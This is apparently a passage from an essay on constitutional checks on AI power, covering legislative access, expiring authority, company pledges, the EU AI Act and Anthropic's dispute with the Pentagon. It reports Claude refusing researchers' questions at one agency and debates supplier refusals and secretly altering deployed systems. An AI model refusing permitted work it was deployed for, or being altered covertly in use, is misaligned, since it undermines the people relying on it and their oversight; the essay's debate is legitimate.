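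A legislature whose majority supports the president may not want to investigate the executive. A minority of members should therefore also have the right to use the legislature's AI and to demand the data it needs, just as a quarter of the Bundestag's members can require it to set up an inquiry.

The legislature and courts would also need to keep access to their AI even when the executive wants to cut it off. Harris and Cho note in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that the Commerce Department reportedly put export controls on two of Anthropic's models on 12 June 2026 and lifted them on 30 June. The controls cut off access to at least one of them. A court that rents a model could lose it the same way in the middle of a case, so it would be safer with a copy on its own machines and a budget that the executive can't cut alone.

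### Authority that expires

Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues would also make AI's decision-making authority lapse unless someone renews it. They worry most about emergencies, when governments adopt tools such as contact-tracing apps or wider predictive policing and then keep them. Unlike most checks, expiry works even if nobody has a motive to act. A surveillance system would end if a divided legislature could not agree to renew it, even if that legislature could never have agreed to ban it.

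Ending an agency's legal authority to use an AI system is easier than removing the system. After Trump ordered federal agencies in February 2026 to stop using Anthropic's technology, the armed forces went on using Claude to help identify targets in Iran. According to Abiri, it was too deeply built into classified systems to remove. If a president's order couldn't quickly end the military's use of an AI system, the expiry of a permit from the legislature probably wouldn't either. A constitutional designer should therefore require an agency to show, before each renewal of its permit, that it can still do its work without the system.

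### The pledges, the accord and the statutes

Most of these proposals are only ideas, but companies and governments have started on weaker versions of some. On 12 September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board committees. An Illinois statute, SB 315, provides for audits from 2028. The European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since August 2026.

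| Measure | Motive | Means | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders may want to find problems, but also to stay welcome | They can watch the work from inside | A company can withdraw its pledge |
| White House accord | Depends on who picks the auditors | It has no legal force | A company can leave, and the president chooses the overseer |
| Illinois SB 315 | Depends on who picks the auditors | Audits start in 2028 | A company can't cancel it, but Congress could override it |
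| EU powers | The Commission doesn't depend on the companies or on an American president | It can demand documents, evaluate models and impose fines | A company can't switch it off |

Embedded evaluators could be more useful than their lack of legal power suggests. If a company publicly promised to admit them and then turned them away, people would notice the breach, just as they would if a prison turned away doctors with a right to visit. This works only if the evaluators are free to say what happened.

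The White House accord is the weakest of the four as a constitutional check. It relies on companies to control themselves and puts no limit on the president's use of AI. The Associated Press reported that Trump would name its overseer, so companies that displeased him might have more to fear from the accord than companies that helped him abuse his power.

The EU has the strongest powers. It can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. But the Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, which are among the systems most useful in a coup. All four measures deal mainly with company heads who command AI and would do little to stop a president who commanded it.

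### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic's dispute with the defence department tests whether a private supplier can check the state. According to Harris and Cho, the company wanted two exceptions: fully autonomous weapons, for which it said current AI was not reliable enough, and mass surveillance of Americans, which it said violated their fundamental rights. The department labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, which let it bar the company's products from its own work and that of its contractors.

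The courts have split over this. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California struck down one designation, calling it "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that her ruling left the department free to choose another supplier but not to punish Anthropic for its refusal and public criticism.

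On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the government had shown that Claude refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would violate its terms. The majority thought it reasonable to fear that a refusal during an operation could cost lives. It also held that the law did not require hostile intent, and the dissenting judge disagreed. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that the majority also relied on Anthropic's ability to influence the model through training and updates. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military version after delivery, and Anthropic had since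 resolved the refusals.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, though the designation stands for now. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the decision gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. On 18 November, the administration urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

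Anthropic had a commercial motive to refuse as well as a moral one, since Harris and Cho note that public use of Claude surged after the dispute. But the government could do without Anthropic. By 1 May, the defence department had agreed to use AI from xAI, Google and six other companies in its classified systems. A ruler who needs thousands of soldiers has a problem if many of them refuse, but a ruler who needs only one of several AI suppliers has a problem only if they all refuse. If each of eight suppliers independently had a 70 per cent chance of refusing an abusive request, there would be about a 6 per cent chance that all eight would refuse. Having several suppliers protects the state from a disloyal company, but it also makes any one company's refusal a weaker check on the state.

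The punishment may weaken it further. Even if Anthropic eventually wins, other suppliers have seen that refusing can lead to months in court and the loss of other customers.

The government's complaint also has some merit. Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, said on television that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). That is broader than the two exceptions Anthropic describes. On either account, an unelected company would be deciding what an elected government's army may do. Someone who presumes that rulers are untrustworthy should presume the same of a supplier that trains the army's AI. Anthropic's trust and founders can restrain its chief executive, but they don't answer to the public either.

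If a supplier openly refuses certain uses by publishing its limits before signing a contract, the state can still go elsewhere, and voters can ask why it wants to. The law could protect such refusals from retaliation, as Lin's ruling does. But a supplier that could secretly change or disable a system during a war would have a power that no private party should hold, so the law could also forbid suppliers to alter a system in use without the consent of several officials from different institutions.

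Limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance also belong in a statute that binds the defence department and all its suppliers, so that the department can't escape them by switching companies. Congress might not pass such a statute while the president's party controls it, since the party has little reason to restrain him and he could veto the bill. Until Congress passes one, a supplier's refusal still helps, because the department has to look for another company and the public may learn what the department wanted to do.
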